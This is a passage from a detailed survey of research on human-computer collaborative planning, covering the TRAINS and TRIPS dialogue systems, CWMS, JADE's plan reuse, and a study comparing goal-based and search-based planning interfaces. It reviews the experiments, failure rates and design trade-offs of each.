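| 5 | User accepted the delay and turned to the route from Atlanta to Syracuse | User | Acceptance, new focus |
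| 6 | Program asked which route to use | Program | Request for constraints |
| 7 | User named Charleston and Pittsburgh | Program still led: the user answered | Constraints |
| 8 | Program drew a route through Cincinnati and warned of delays from construction | Program | Proposal and criticism |
| 9 | User asked for Charleston and Buffalo instead | User | Correction |
| 10 | Program drew the new route | User still led: the program complied | Proposal |
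| 11–12 | User approved, and the program gave a polite reply | Neither | Acceptance |
| 13 | User asked for a route from Philadelphia to Montreal | User | Focus and constraints |
| 14 | Program drew it | User still led: the program complied | Proposal |
| 15 | User approved and ended the session | User | Acceptance |

Turns 4 and 5 best show the value of early proposals. The user had not told the program how much delay was acceptable, and might not have thought about it until the delay at Toledo came up. The warning let the user accept the five-hour delay in two words, without explaining why it did not matter.

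The program probably took the lead the other two times because of limits the group had built into it. Ferguson and colleagues deliberately weakened the route planner so that users would have to get involved. It could find only paths with fewer than four hops (stretches of track between neighbouring cities), and it chose among the possible paths at random. They say that at turn 6 the program had too few constraints to propose a route. But the user had already given both ends of the route, and a planner that could find longer paths would not have needed to ask. At turn 8, a planner that compared travel times would probably have avoided Cincinnati.

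### What people discuss when they plan together

The group based its case for conversation partly on its analysis of one hour of talk between people, taken from an eight-hour collection. The speakers used only about half of their utterances to suggest courses of action (23%) or evaluate options (25%). They used another 13% to clarify or confirm what someone had said, 10% to discuss how to go about the problem, 10% to summarise courses of action, and 7% to identify problems or alternatives.

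Clarification and discussion of strategy together took up as much of the conversation as suggesting courses of action. A stronger route planner could have replaced some of the suggestions, but it would have done little to help with clarification or strategy. Ferguson and colleagues expected people to spend an even larger share of the conversation evaluating options with a computer, because it could run more and larger analyses than a human partner. TRAINS-95 supported only part of this evaluation: it warned users about delays without being asked, but the published session contains no comparison of two complete plans.

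### TRAINS-95 with 16 beginners

In *A task-based evaluation of the TRAINS-95 dialogue system*, Sikorski and Allen (1996) judged the program by how long people took to develop a solution with it and how good the final plan was. This was a big improvement on the demonstrations of SOCAP and O-Plan, whose published accounts contain hardly any measurements of people using them.

Ferguson and colleagues report that 16 undergraduates from computer science courses, none of whom had used TRAINS before, watched a two-minute training video and then attempted five problems each. The students completed the task in 73 of the 80 sessions. Ferguson and colleagues suspected this was a record for newcomers to an AI planning system, but noted that the task was very simple.

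Each participant solved some problems by speech and others by keyboard. With speech, they needed 68% of the time they needed with the keyboard. The plans were of similar quality, measured by how long the trains would take to travel the routes. Speech was faster even though the recogniser got only about three in four words right.

But all seven failures came in spoken sessions. Participants had to use speech for two of the first four problems, and 12 of the 16 chose it for the fifth, which made 44 spoken sessions and 36 keyboard sessions. In three of the failures, the user misread what the program had done and stopped, believing the plan was finished. In the other four, the program proposed a poor route, and recognition errors led it to treat the user's rejection as acceptance. When the user kept trying to improve the route, the program treated each attempt as a request to extend it, and the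 train overshot its destination.

These four sessions show the weakness of proposing early. The method allows for bad guesses, but here the program also failed to recognise the correction. Better recovery from errors can help. *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator*, an analysis of later spoken dialogue systems, found that word errors reduced task completion less in 2001 than in 2000, and attributed this to better strategies for completing tasks despite the errors.

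### TRAINS-96 and the plans that users lost

TRAINS-96 added realistic distances and travel times, and the group wanted to make routes easier for users to change. In *TRAINS-96 System Evaluation*, Stent and Allen (1997) tested the system on 16 new people, mostly undergraduates, with the same five tasks. They treated each person's first dialogue as training, which left 64 dialogues.

In 17 of the 64, the final plan did not meet the goals:

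- In seven, the user had met every goal at some point and then lost at least one while altering routes.
- In six, the user never met all the goals.
- In four, the user wrongly believed that the plan met them.

The system crashed in another five dialogues, so 42 of the 59 that ran to the end succeeded. TRAINS-95 had failed in only seven of 80, but the comparison is rough. The participants were different, and TRAINS-96 gave them travel times to consider, which may have led more of them to try to improve a plan that already worked.

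Stent and Allen found that in some dialogues people spent over two-thirds of their time altering routes. One participant had a complete plan after two minutes and then spent almost seven more trying to change a single route. According to the raw data, the plan did not meet the goals when the session ended.

Users contributed to some of these difficulties. A few dropped words and gave orders such as "Send train Chicago to Toledo." Others tried to change a route that was no longer under discussion without signaling the change with a word such as "instead." Recognition errors also contributed. But Stent and Allen conclude that in most cases the problem was in the discourse manager, which interpreted the user's requests, or in the planner. People would ask for a change in five or six different ways, and the system would reject every request. Part of the trouble came from a bug in the problem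 solver that the group later fixed.

Several participants wanted a way to go back and cancel a route they had set earlier. One proposed letting users lock a route so that the program could not change it until they unlocked it. A lock would have protected the finished parts of a plan while the user experimented with the rest. O-Plan's users, who could not keep that program on one version of a plan, might have welcomed something similar.

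The problem solver could already undo changes to restore an earlier state of the plan. A reliable way to trigger the undo, such as a button on the screen, might have saved several of the seven lost plans. Conversation works well for describing a new route, but a program is much less likely to misunderstand a button press than a conversational request to undo.

### Did better language processing help?

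Stent and Allen also used the experiment to test two changes to the way TRAINS handled speech.

The first was a post-parser, which repaired the parser's output. In one example, the recogniser turned a user's "Send the Pittsburgh train to Toronto" into "Send it Pittsburgh train to Toronto", which the parser split into three speech acts: "send it", "Pittsburgh train" and "to Toronto". The post-parser had a template for each type of verb, listing what the verb could go with. Since a verb of motion can take a destination, it joined "send it" to "to Toronto". The reference module then had to identify which train "it" meant. The post-parser could also correct the type of a speech act, for example by treating "I want to go to Chicago" as a goal instead of a plain statement. Each participant had the post-parser switched on for about half the tasks.

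The other change was speech feedback, which displayed the recognised words as the user spoke. Half the participants had it throughout. Stent and Allen expected it to slow people down, because they had noticed that users who could see the recogniser's output spoke unnecessarily slowly and oversimplified their language.

The averages mostly matched what Stent and Allen expected. People were faster with the post-parser in four of the five tasks, and faster without feedback in the same four. The exception was the fifth task, where one person spent 24 minutes and still did not meet the goals. None of the differences was statistically significant, and they say that such an experiment would need at least 100 participants.

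The raw data give another reason for caution. Dialogues that did not crash averaged 288 seconds with the post-parser and 362 without it. But these averages include failures, so a short time may come from either an efficient user or one who gave up early. The failure rate was 29% in both conditions (nine of 31 dialogues with the post-parser and eight of 28 without). The post-parser may have saved time, but there is no sign that it helped more people reach a correct plan. Users who had feedback took longer (346 seconds against 302) but failed slightly less often (seven of 28 dialogues against ten of 31).

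Feedback had a clearer effect on what people blamed. After each task, participants rated possible causes of difficulty on a ten-point scale. Those who could see the recognised words gave speech recognition errors an average of 6.1, compared with 4.0 among those who could not. The group had deliberately weakened the route planner, and Stent and Allen traced most of the trouble with changing routes to either the planner or the discourse manager. Participants still gave the planner the lowest rating overall, 3.5.

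A user who misdiagnoses a problem will probably guide the program badly. For example, a user who thinks the program misheard will repeat the sentence more clearly, which doesn't help if the program understood the words but applied them to the wrong route. The program would have helped by stating which train and route it was about to change.

### A task that required questions

Each session ended with a sixth task, which Stent and Allen left out of the main results. Seven trains stood in different cities, and the user had to bring as many as possible to Scranton. No two routes could share a stretch of track, and no route could take more than 25 hours. Under these limits, five of the seven trains could get there.

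Only two of the 16 participants satisfied all the constraints. Stent and Allen attribute these successes and the near misses to "pure luck", because those participants had not asked how long their routes would take and so could not have known whether they were within the limit. The program could answer such questions, and the practice sentences given to everyone included "How far is that route?" Some participants had asked questions in earlier dialogues that the system failed to interpret, and had concluded that it couldn't handle questions. Stent and Allen believed that most of the others had not read the instructions carefully enough.

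Across all six tasks, fewer than half the participants used questions to help solve the problems. This goes against the expectation that people would spend more of their time evaluating options once a computer could do the analysis. In this task, the program could have shown each route's travel time without being asked, as it already did with delays, and users would then have found out about the 25-hour limit.

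### What a deliberately weak planner can test

Ferguson and colleagues write that it would have been easy to build a planner that solved these problems as soon as the user stated the goals. With three trains and three cities, a program could find the fastest route for each of the nine possible pairings, then compare the totals for the six ways of assigning the trains. It would need further checks for routes that interfere with each other, but the problem is tiny compared with those SOCAP or O-Plan handled.

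The experimenters also designed the tasks so that users had to help plan the routes. Each of the five main tasks included a route of more than four hops, which was longer than the planner could find by itself, so the user had to suggest a city along the way. The high success rate of TRAINS-95 therefore shows that beginners could supply what the planner lacked. The experiment left open whether their involvement produced better plans than a computer could have made alone, because nobody ran a strong planner by itself on the same tasks. Nobody tested people working alone with just the map and a table of distances, either.

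The TRAINS-96 data allow a rough check on plan quality. Stent and Allen write that people who completed a task generally arrived at similar solutions. This was true of some tasks, but on the first task the successful plans ranged from 53 to 108 hours of travel. Travel times are recorded for 38 of the 42 successful plans, and these plans took on average 23% longer than the best plan any participant found for the same task. A competent route planner would have matched or beaten that best plan every time. Most participants only wanted to finish the task, though, and the planner was offering them random routes.

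The group deliberately used a weak planner for two reasons. First, it thought nobody was likely to build a perfect planner for a realistic problem, so working with a weak planner on an easy problem was practice for a hard one. Second, even a perfect route planner would need the rest of the system, because people change their goals and reject plans for reasons they don't state. Both are good reasons to build a dialogue system this way, and the experiments fairly tested whether the dialogue worked.

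The handicap is less convincing as a test of human steering, because it called for a different kind of help than planners for real logistics problems usually need. Those planners fail mostly because they lack knowledge that an experienced person may have, such as the state of a road or how much a delay matters. The TRAINS planner failed because it could not search more than a few hops ahead and chose at random. Users mostly supplied the name of a city on the way, which an ordinary shortest-path program could have provided. Accepting the five-hour delay at Toledo was a more valuable judgement, but the experimental tasks left little room for such judgements, since the instructions set the destinations and listed the places to avoid.

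A fairer test would have used a strong planner and given the users relevant information that the program lacked. For example, the experimenters could have told half of the users that one train carried urgent medicine. If people working with the program had then made better plans than the program alone, the improvement could only have come from what they knew. The next Rochester system, TRIPS, at least tackled harder problems. According to the University of Rochester's *A Comparison of TRAINS and TRIPS*, it had to deliver cargo with several kinds of vehicle, whereas TRAINS only routed trains between cities.

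## TRIPS: conversation about larger plans and alternatives

In the TRAINS experiments, people used a deliberately weakened route planner on a problem that a better planner could have solved alone. TRIPS, The Rochester Interactive Planning System, used a stronger planner on a harder problem. Ferguson and Allen introduced the system in a 1998 paper, *TRIPS*, and their 1999 demonstration paper of the same name lists Rome Laboratory and DARPA among the funders.

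In the main scenario, a hurricane is approaching Pacifica and the user has to evacuate the island with trucks and helicopters, possibly under limits on time or cost. In a University of Rochester transcript of a session with an early version, seven groups of people are spread across four towns, and two trucks and a helicopter are at Delta. The university says the research group wanted scenarios complex enough that people would need the program's help.

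### The programs behind the conversation

TRIPS divided the planning among several specialist programs, which a component called the problem-solving manager called on as needed:

- The task decomposer breaks an objective into tasks, much as an HTN planner does.
- The plan establisher works out how these tasks fit together in time and which facts each depends on. It cannot add actions of its own.
- The router finds paths. In *Towards Intelligent Collaborative Assistants*, Ferguson, Allen and colleagues explain that it accepts requests such as "via Calypso", "along the coast" or "avoiding highways".
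- The scheduler gives every action a start and an end time. Finding such a schedule is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, so TRIPS used an approximation.
- The simulator runs the plan many times with random variation, then searches the results for events that strongly affect whether the plan succeeds.

Suppose the simulator runs an evacuation 100 times and the plan fails in 20 runs, nearly always after mud closes the coastal road before the second truck returns. An average finishing time wouldn't show this pattern, but a warning about the road would let the user plan for the closure.

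The problem-solving manager kept each plan at four levels of detail. The top level contained the objectives, including any deadline. The second was an abstract plan that left some choices open, and the third was a "straw plan" with every choice made and every action scheduled. The lowest level described the expected state of the island before, during and after the plan.

With this arrangement, TRIPS could leave decisions open and still make a complete proposal early. The user saw the straw plan on a map and a timeline, and so had something concrete to object to. According to Allen and Ferguson, an objection usually became a new constraint on the abstract plan or the objectives, which TRIPS then used to generate another straw plan.

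### Adding to a plan without disturbing it

To keep the plan stable when the user added something, TRIPS tried three methods, starting with the least disruptive. Imagine that one truck is already due to evacuate Abyss and another Barnacle, and the user now wants a medical team delivered to Abyss:

1. TRIPS keeps everything in the plan fixed and tries to fit the new actions around it. The team might simply ride out on the truck that is going to Abyss anyway.
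2. If that fails, perhaps because the team isn't ready when the truck leaves, TRIPS reworks the Abyss task and keeps the Barnacle task fixed.
3. If the later departure from Abyss interferes with Barnacle, TRIPS reworks the whole plan.

Allen and Ferguson report that the first method handled the vast majority of additions. They give no count, and their evacuation problems were simple. If most vehicles and roads were already in use, TRIPS would presumably have to rework existing tasks more often.

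### Acts that change the shared problem

TRIPS interpreted what people said as problem-solving acts, which are attempts to do something to the problem or the plan. Allen, Ferguson and Stent (2001), in *An Architecture For More Realistic Conversational Systems*, list four kinds of thing these acts apply to: objectives, solutions, resources such as trucks, and situations, which may be hypothetical. The main acts are as follows, with examples from Pacifica:

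| Act | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Introduce an objective, solution, resource or situation | Propose evacuating Exodus |
| Select | Focus on one of them, including one set aside earlier | Go back to the helicopter plan |
| Evaluate | Work out some property of a solution | Ask how long the helicopter plan takes |
| Compare | Judge two solutions to the same objective | Ask whether trucks would be faster |
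| Modify | Change part of a solution or the resources | Send the truck to Abyss instead of Barnacle |
| Repair | Make an old solution work again | Reroute the trucks after a road closes |
| Abandon | Give up an objective or reject a solution | Drop the bus plan |

Either the person or the program can propose an act, but some acts take effect only if the other accepts. Acts of communication, such as describing a solution or explaining a decision, succeed if the other party understands them.

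### A conversation with a what-if question

Allen and Ferguson wrote a short dialogue to illustrate the range of acts. They call it hypothetical and "somewhat whimsical", so it isn't a record of what the program could do. It gives only the user's side, and readers are meant to imagine TRIPS responding with a revised plan each time.

| What the user wants | Problem-solving act |
|---|---|
| Get the people from Exodus to Delta as soon as possible | Introduce an objective |
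| Use a helicopter | Refine the objective |
| Use a helicopter from Bath instead | Modify the solution |
| Scratch that | Undo |
| Know how long it will take | Evaluate |
| Take the people to Calypso instead | Modify the objective |
| Fly them to High Pass junction first | Specify part of the solution |
| Take them on to Calypso by truck | Extend the solution |
| Know what would happen with buses instead | Compare options |
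| Forget it | Reject an option |
| Use the bus plan then | Select an option |
| Forget the whole thing, because the weather has changed | Cancel the plan and its objective |

TRIPS has to treat the question about buses differently from the earlier request for another helicopter, although both contain the word "instead". If it replaced the truck with buses in its only copy of the plan, the user could not compare the two options. It has to keep the truck plan, build a second plan with buses and evaluate both.

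"Forget it" is harder to interpret. It comes right after the question about buses, so it sounds like a rejection of the buses, but the user then chooses the bus plan. The user either meant to reject the truck plan or changed their mind. A program that deleted the wrong option would have to rebuild it, so it would be safer to keep rejected options for a while.

TRIPS mostly interpreted what people said as being about the same plan. If the wording didn't make clear which act they meant, it tried to interpret a request first as an extension of the current solution, then as a modification, and finally as a new objective. It also checked whether an interpretation fitted the plan. For example, "Send truck one to Abyss instead of Bath" makes sense only if truck one is going to Bath somewhere in the plan. If Bath was part of the objective, TRIPS changed the objective and planned again. Otherwise,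 it changed only the trips.

The preference for extensions suited most requests, but it could lead the program to mistake a correction for an extension. This had caused some TRAINS-95 users to fail, and it could still happen in TRIPS if the recogniser missed the word "instead". Another major cause of failure, according to Allen and Ferguson, was that people often suggested an action without mentioning the goal behind it. TRIPS then had no objective to attach the action to and could not make some of the changes users asked for later.

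What-if reasoning was one of the less developed parts of the prototype, which could compare options only in limited ways. Allen and Ferguson listed better support for it as future work.

### Answering, asking and volunteering

Early versions of TRIPS mainly reacted to the user. They could take the initiative to clarify or correct something, but couldn't turn the conversation to a different part of the task. Allen and colleagues thought this unnatural, because people often change topic like this. In one of their recordings of pairs planning an emergency response, one person suggests three helicopter trips, and the other replies by proposing to send an ambulance somewhere.

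The 2001 design gives these decisions to a component called the Behavioral Agent, which bases them on what the user has just said, the program's own goals and obligations, and events reported from outside. Suppose the user asks how long a trip to Abyss will take just as a report arrives that mud has closed the road. The Behavioral Agent could report the closure first, since the answer may depend on it. The question would stay on a list of obligations, and the program should still respond to it, even if only with an apology.

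The program may also have to determine whether a statement calls for action. If a user says that a bridge is blocked, the user could be giving a reason to change a route or asking to have the bridge reopened. TRIPS was designed to check whether any existing plan used the bridge, and whether reopening a bridge was a sensible goal in that setting.

### From TRIPS to a general model

The group later turned these ideas into a general account of dialogue. In *Managing Communicative Intentions with Collaborative Problem Solving*, Blaylock, Allen and Ferguson (2003) define a speaker's intention as an attempt to change a problem-solving state that both parties share. For example, a speaker who says "let's use a helicopter" is proposing a change to the shared solution, which happens only if the other party agrees.

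Implementing the model took much longer. Allen, Teng and Galescu write in *Dialogue as Collaborative Problem Solving* that nobody had implemented it directly. Each system built since TRIPS had used a version made for one application, with special rules for working out what users meant. The paper appeared online in January 2026, but its main example treats 2019 as the coming year, so the work probably dates from about 2018.

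CWMS, the Collaborative World Modeling System, is a prototype from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida. It helps analysts connect existing simulations of crops, trade and food supply. Its acts for handling goals are adopt, select, defer, abandon and release. Releasing a goal means agreeing that the work on it is finished.

CWMS interprets a remark in two stages. One component uses the wording and the conversation so far to guess which act the user intended. Another checks the guess against the state of the problem, and if it rejects the guess, the first component tries the next most likely one. CWMS treats "Can you analyze food insecurity in Sudan next year" as a proposal to adopt a goal, although it is literally a question about ability. "Can you repeat what you said" has the same form, but repeating a sentence isn't a goal in the analysis, so CWMS treats it as a request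 about the conversation.

Under the model, the program works on its own until it needs the user's agreement, and then makes a proposal.

Unlike the Pacifica example, the dialogue that Allen and colleagues print for CWMS comes from the running system. The program first proposes child malnutrition as the measure of food insecurity. The user agrees, and the program estimates that 39% of children will be malnourished. The user then asks what would happen in an El Niño year, and this is what follows:

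1. The program treats the question as acceptance of the 39% estimate, since the user has moved on without objecting.
2. It works out a chain of simulations from weather to crops, from crops to available food, and from food to malnutrition.
3. No weather records exist for the coming year, so it plans to run the crop simulation on 30 past years and give more weight to those with an El Niño.
4. It displays the plan and asks for approval, and the user agrees.
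5. It runs the chain with ordinary weather and with El Niño weather, and reports that malnutrition "increases by 5%".

The user might need to ask another question to interpret the result. A 5% increase could mean a rise of five percentage points, from 39% to 44% of children, or a rise of 5% of the original 39%, to about 41%.

When the user asks how to reduce the harm, the program has no direct answer, so it displays a diagram of causes. The user picks the planting date, and the program offers to vary it. It tests weekly dates from a month before the usual date to a month after, simulating each of the roughly nine dates with 30 years of weather, for a total of about 270 seasons. It then recommends planting a week early. The idea of changing the planting date comes from the user, and the program does the calculations, which would be very tedious by hand.

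The same language software also supports assistants for biologists and composers, and programs that plan with toy blocks or play cooperative games. Most of these applications have little to do with military logistics, which is evidence that the approach to dialogue was reusable.

### What people achieved with TRIPS

There is much less evidence from users for TRIPS than for TRAINS. The 1999 paper invited conference visitors to try the program with only basic guidance, and Allen and colleagues wrote in 2001 that untrained users had held successful dialogues with it on several simple problems. Allen and Ferguson add that such users had "a good chance" of making a useful evacuation plan that met the goals. None of the three papers reports the number of users, a success rate or a planning time.

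In their one comparison, Allen and Ferguson say that users generally solved the problems no faster with the program than they would have with another person who had the same information. They don't say whether they timed any human pairs, so this may be only an impression. They wanted an untrained user working with the program to be faster and better than two people, and they thought this was feasible within five years.

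The completion rates and times published for the TRAINS trials give a reasonable idea of how often beginners succeeded with an easy problem. The reports on TRIPS support only the claim that some beginners could succeed with a harder one. The CWMS paper includes no user study, and Allen and colleagues say that much work remained before analysts could use the system.

Ferguson and Allen designed TRIPS with experiments in mind. It could replay sessions and set up the same scenario repeatedly, so the group could have compared people using TRIPS with people working alone and with the planner running by itself. The papers report no such comparison.

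### Did Rochester improve planning or only the interface?

Kim, Banks and Shah, in *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users' High-level Strategies* (2017), say that TRAINS and TRIPS concentrated on the interface (language processing, dialogue and displays). The TRAINS group had already acknowledged, in an abstract in *Publications by George Ferguson*, that traditional planning technology played no major role in the earlier system, TRAINS-95, and that it was difficult to see where it would fit.

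The Rochester group had already argued for this approach in another abstract, from 1996, saying that treating the person as an essential part of planning changes which problems matter. Ferguson and Allen add that large problems would take too long to solve completely even if users could state their goals fully in advance. Revising a rough plan therefore matters more than producing one from nothing.

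This is a good answer about the design of TRIPS. The group changed the planner itself so that it could add to a plan while disturbing it as little as possible, and better speech input or a better map display would not have provided that. The objection is stronger about results, because the group didn't measure whether the plans people made with TRIPS were better than the planner's own.

Kim and colleagues measured something close to this. They gave 36 people two standard planning problems each, one about flights and one about satellites, and asked for a general strategy as well as a plan. The experimenters translated the strategies into preferences for an automated planner. Kim and colleagues report that this improved its plans by 12.6% on average. That figure matches the average for the four groups of problems with statistically significant gains. The average is about 8% if it includes the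 two simplest groups, where the effect was close to zero.

In five of the six groups, the plans people made themselves were better still. In one flight problem, the planner's solution cost 18,210 units without a strategy and an average of 15,840 with one, while people's own plans averaged 7,869. People evidently had useful ideas about these problems that a short statement of strategy did not convey to the planner.

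The experimenters also interpreted the strategies by hand, a task that TRIPS tried to automate. They could not translate 19 of the 72 strategies because the wording was too vague, as with the advice to "pass by any bottlenecks". A program that could ask which bottlenecks the person meant might have been able to use some of these strategies.

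## Prodigy and ForMAT: reusing old plans, and whether users should see the search

The TRAINS and TRIPS users began each plan from scratch. Military staffs can often start from an existing plan, because they keep deployment plans on file, sometimes for years, and revise them in a crisis. *Joint Assistant for Deployment and Execution (JADE)* (Mulvehill, Hyde and Rager, 2001) describes a system for doing this faster. JADE grew out of one of the initiative's technology integration experiments and combined three programs. ForMAT, begun at MITRE and continued at BBN, stored and retrieved past deployment plans. Prodigy/Analogy, a planner from Carnegie Mellon, could reuse the reasoning behind an earlier plan. PARKA, a database program from the University of Maryland, handled large searches of the stored plans.

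### What ForMAT stored

ForMAT's plans use the same kind of deployment data that DART checked, grouped into force modules. A force module is a set of combat and support units, sometimes with their supplies, that together meet a need of the mission. Each unit has its own line in the data. Modules can contain other modules, so an evacuation force might consist of four smaller modules.

Mulvehill and Caroli report in *JADE* that the library held 33 plans, 431 force modules and 17,169 unit lines in 1999. A module averages about 40 lines, so a user who finds a suitable one can copy a good deal of earlier work at once.

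Each module can be found by the features attached to it, such as "function: medical" or "destination: Honduras". ForMAT derives some of these features from codes in the data, and users add the rest. An exact search returns only modules with the features requested. A generalised search also uses hierarchies of values, so a request for Kauai might turn up a module once sent to another Hawaiian island.

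Users could also record which mission goal a module served. According to Mulvehill and Caroli, the standard deployment data had no explicit link to the course of action, so a reader could see that an engineer battalion was going to a certain port, but not what it was supposed to do there.

### Replaying the reasons for a plan

Prodigy works backwards from goals. It repeatedly chooses a goal to work on, an operator that could achieve it, and the objects the operator will use. It also decides when to fix an action's place in the plan and when to continue with unachieved goals. Prodigy/Analogy stores its justifications for such choices with the finished plan and checks them when it reuses the plan for a new problem.

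Here is an invented example from Pacifica. The stored plan evacuates Abyss by truck:

- Use a truck, because the road is open.
- Send fuel to Abyss, because the truck needs it for the drive back.
- Reserve hospital beds in Delta, because some of the evacuees are injured.

The new problem is to evacuate Barnacle, where people are also injured but the road is closed. Replay would go like this:

1. The program matches the old goal to the new one and substitutes Barnacle for Abyss.
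2. It checks the reason for using a truck. The road is closed, so it looks for another operator and finds the helicopter.
3. It drops the fuel delivery, which was in the plan only to serve the truck.
4. It keeps the hospital beds, because the reason for them still holds.

A program that copied only the list of actions would have sent fuel to Barnacle for a truck that was never coming.

### A hurricane plan from retrieval to revision

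Prodigy could generate an entire deployment plan, but JADE's developers used it only to make suggestions, and the user decided which forces went where and when.

US Southern Command gave the developers data from the relief operation after Hurricane Mitch, which struck Central America in 1998. Mulvehill and colleagues reproduce several screens that use the Honduras scenario. Put in order, they show roughly this process:

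1. A parser reads the mission guidance and lists the tasks it finds. They include search and rescue, humanitarian assistance and security for American forces, all in Honduras.
2. A front end passes the goals and the facts about the situation from ForMAT to Prodigy, which can suggest similar past plans or particular modules.
3. The user sees a ranked list of modules from the library. The number beside each one appears to count matching features. Two modules have a 5. Those with a 4 include the main module from an evacuation plan for Sri Lanka and the Army's 45th Support Group.
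4. The user copies the support group into the new plan, which can be done by dragging it onto Honduras on the map. The module has 19 unit lines, among them engineers, helicopters, trucks, an air ambulance unit and a laundry.
5. A suggestions window reminds the user to change the arrival port and destination to places in or near Honduras. It also lists goals that need a module: temporary bridges, a bypass, troops, humanitarian assistance and disaster relief.
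6. The user edits the module. In its revised form, its destination is Honduras and its recorded goals are building a bypass and disaster relief. The user can accept, reject or ignore each suggestion, then save the finished plan for others to reuse.

Most of the suggestions on the screen are reminders of unfinished work, much like entries on O-Plan's agenda. The user learns from them that the plan needs bridges, but not whether the support group's engineers could build them.

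The goals were also awkward for a planner, which normally took end states such as "the bypass is open". "Send troops" is an action, "disaster relief" is a broad aim, and "temporary bridges" is close to a detail of some larger task. Prodigy's developers had to adapt it to accept goals in the mix of forms that people used.

### Why the reasons matter when a person changes the plan

Someone who edits a plan rarely wants to change only one line. Other parts may have been there because of that line, and the program has to know which. Polyak and Tate (1998), in *Rationale in planning*, review how planners have recorded such knowledge, which they divide into three kinds:

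- **Causes:** what an action is for. The fuel delivery lets the truck drive back.
- **Dependencies:** which parts of the plan rest on which earlier choices. The fuel delivery rests on the choice of a truck.
- **Decisions:** what the alternatives were, and why someone chose this one. The dispatcher preferred a truck because the helicopter might be needed for a medical emergency.

They illustrate dependencies with a robot planner that Hayes described in 1975. The robot has to push two boxes together and plans a route through several rooms, but on the way it finds a door locked. A simple planner would go back to the choice that led to the locked door and discard everything it had planned since then, including work unrelated to the door.

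Hayes's planner kept a second graph that linked each decision to the steps it had produced. It traced the blocked step to one decision, then removed that decision, a later decision that depended on it, and the three steps those decisions had added to the plan. It could then plan a detour through another room without changing the unrelated parts of the plan.

The same record helps when a person makes the change. The program can limit its suggestions to the parts that depended on the old choice, which avoids replanning everything or leaving in a fuel delivery that no longer fits the plan.

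Dependencies don't record why a person preferred one option over another. Suppose a user replaces the heavy engineer battalion in the Honduras plan with a lighter one. The goal label shows that the module is meant to build a bypass, but not whether an earlier planner chose heavy engineers because the ground required them or because no others were available. The program should warn the user in the first case but not in the second.

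Polyak and Tate say that researchers had paid the least attention to this kind of reason. Prodigy/Analogy let users attach their own justifications to a plan, but the plans in ForMAT's library were built by people, who usually don't write down their reasons unless asked. In 1998 the Carnegie Mellon group was still working with MITRE on extracting even dependencies and orderings from ForMAT's plans. The hurricane example therefore shows reuse guided by goals and features much more clearly than it shows the full replay of a human planner's reasons.

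Writing the reasons down takes time, which is scarce in a crisis. Polyak and Tate's best evidence that the effort is worthwhile comes from software engineering. The developers of a system called Remap reported that better quality and fewer expensive errors outweighed the effort of recording reasons. Polyak and Tate cite no comparable result for military plans.

### What users made of JADE

Mulvehill and Caroli say that building a deployment plan took days or weeks, and that JADE would cut this to about an hour. The later report calls the result of that hour a "preliminary" plan, and elsewhere an 80% solution. Neither account describes a timed comparison, and finishing the other 20% could easily take longer than an hour.

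In an Air Force experiment in 2000, evaluators judged that JADE had met the standards set for its main functions. These included finding old modules quickly and producing a detailed plan, provided the library was adequate and the user was an experienced deployment planner. The evaluators rated it ready for use on technical grounds, but the rating from the military side and the overall rating were both "jury's still out".

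Mulvehill and colleagues report that many users said they were puzzled by the whole process of reusing old plans. Few took full advantage of the features in their searches, and users found the search screen too complicated. The developers had also overestimated how much the typical user knew about deployment planning. At Southern Command, the planner was mainly interested in JADE's reports on existing plans, which is closer to what DART offered.

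Users coped better when they could start from the mission. Given the task of sending medical help by air to hurricane victims on Kauai, they tended to click on phrases in the mission guidance, which the program turned into a query with five features. ForMAT then returned any module that matched at least one of the five, which could leave a long list. The developers added a shortcut that automatically searched the list for a preferred force if the user accepted a suggestion about it. Users said they liked this.

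These are the developers' observations, with no count of users, and they concern searching a library. But they suggest that people found it easier to state the mission's requirements than to operate the search mechanism.

### Showing the search or showing the goals

Michael Cox, who had worked on joining Prodigy to ForMAT, later compared two ways of presenting planning to users. In *Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation*, Cox and Zhang (2007) compared how people performed when an interface presented planning as search and when it presented planning as adjusting goals.

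With the search model, the user follows the planner's logic and links actions through their conditions and effects. With the goal model, the user sees the goals on a visual representation of the situation, assigns resources to them, and shifts the goals as circumstances change. The program may still search for a plan, but the user doesn't need to know how the search works.

The difference is clearest when the original goal is impossible. Suppose a single 50-seat truck must evacuate the 67 students at Barnacle, and it can drive 300 units before the road closes. A round trip takes 190 units, so the truck can make only one. A user working through the search can try different loads and departure orders, but every attempt will fail. A user working with goals can see that one truck isn't enough for 67 people and change the goal to bringing out 50 before the road closes and the other 17 by some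 other means afterwards.

Cox and Zhang conclude that "many users do better" with the goal model. Their study is the most direct test in this line of work of whether users should see the search, and the result favours hiding it from at least some of them. Their summary doesn't give the size of the improvement, and "many" leaves room for users who did worse. If those users lost more in total than the others gained, the average would have fallen.

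Designers need to know who those other users were. People who understand a planner's operators might benefit from a display of its search, while an officer who knows the mission but not the program might find it useless. The experience with SOCAP suggests the same, since only experts could follow the options that SIPE-2 offered before SRI built a simpler interface. If expertise has this effect, one interface won't suit both groups, and a test on novices would exaggerate the advantage that goals offer specialists.

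The goal model's advantage could also have more than one cause, because the model both hides technical detail and lets people settle for less when they can't have everything. Only the second feature helps in the Barnacle example. The two effects are hard to separate by comparing two complete ways of presenting planning, but a designer could test them by letting users of the search display revise their goals too.

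### How far steering by goals can go

Polyak and Tate had already written that human planners are mostly better off working at higher levels of abstraction while the computer manages the details. This was a general judgement, and Cox and Zhang's result gives it some experimental support. This division of work also suits much of what people know, such as whose evacuation matters most.

However, some of what people know is about how to reach a goal. A dispatcher may know that one driver can't work at night, or that a bridge is weaker than the map suggests. Changing the goal wouldn't express either fact. The dispatcher needs to restrict an action or a resource, or to give advice, which is another high-level way of steering the planner. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people's own plans usually beat those a planner made from their stated strategies, which suggests that a brief high-level instruction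 can leave out much of what a person knows.

When users steer by goals, the program also has to explain which goals conflict. If it reports only that no plan exists, the user has to guess which goal to give up. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) compared explanations given in conversation with a large language model to explanations from fixed templates in a more traditional interface. People using the language model performed better. Among them, those who asked more questions tended to get better results, although this could be because more capable or more interested people asked more. All the participants were lay users working on a single, moderately difficult problem. The researchers suspect that experts would ask more complex questions and so make more use of the language model, but have not tested this.

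## The Advisable Planner: instructions that restrict the planner's choices

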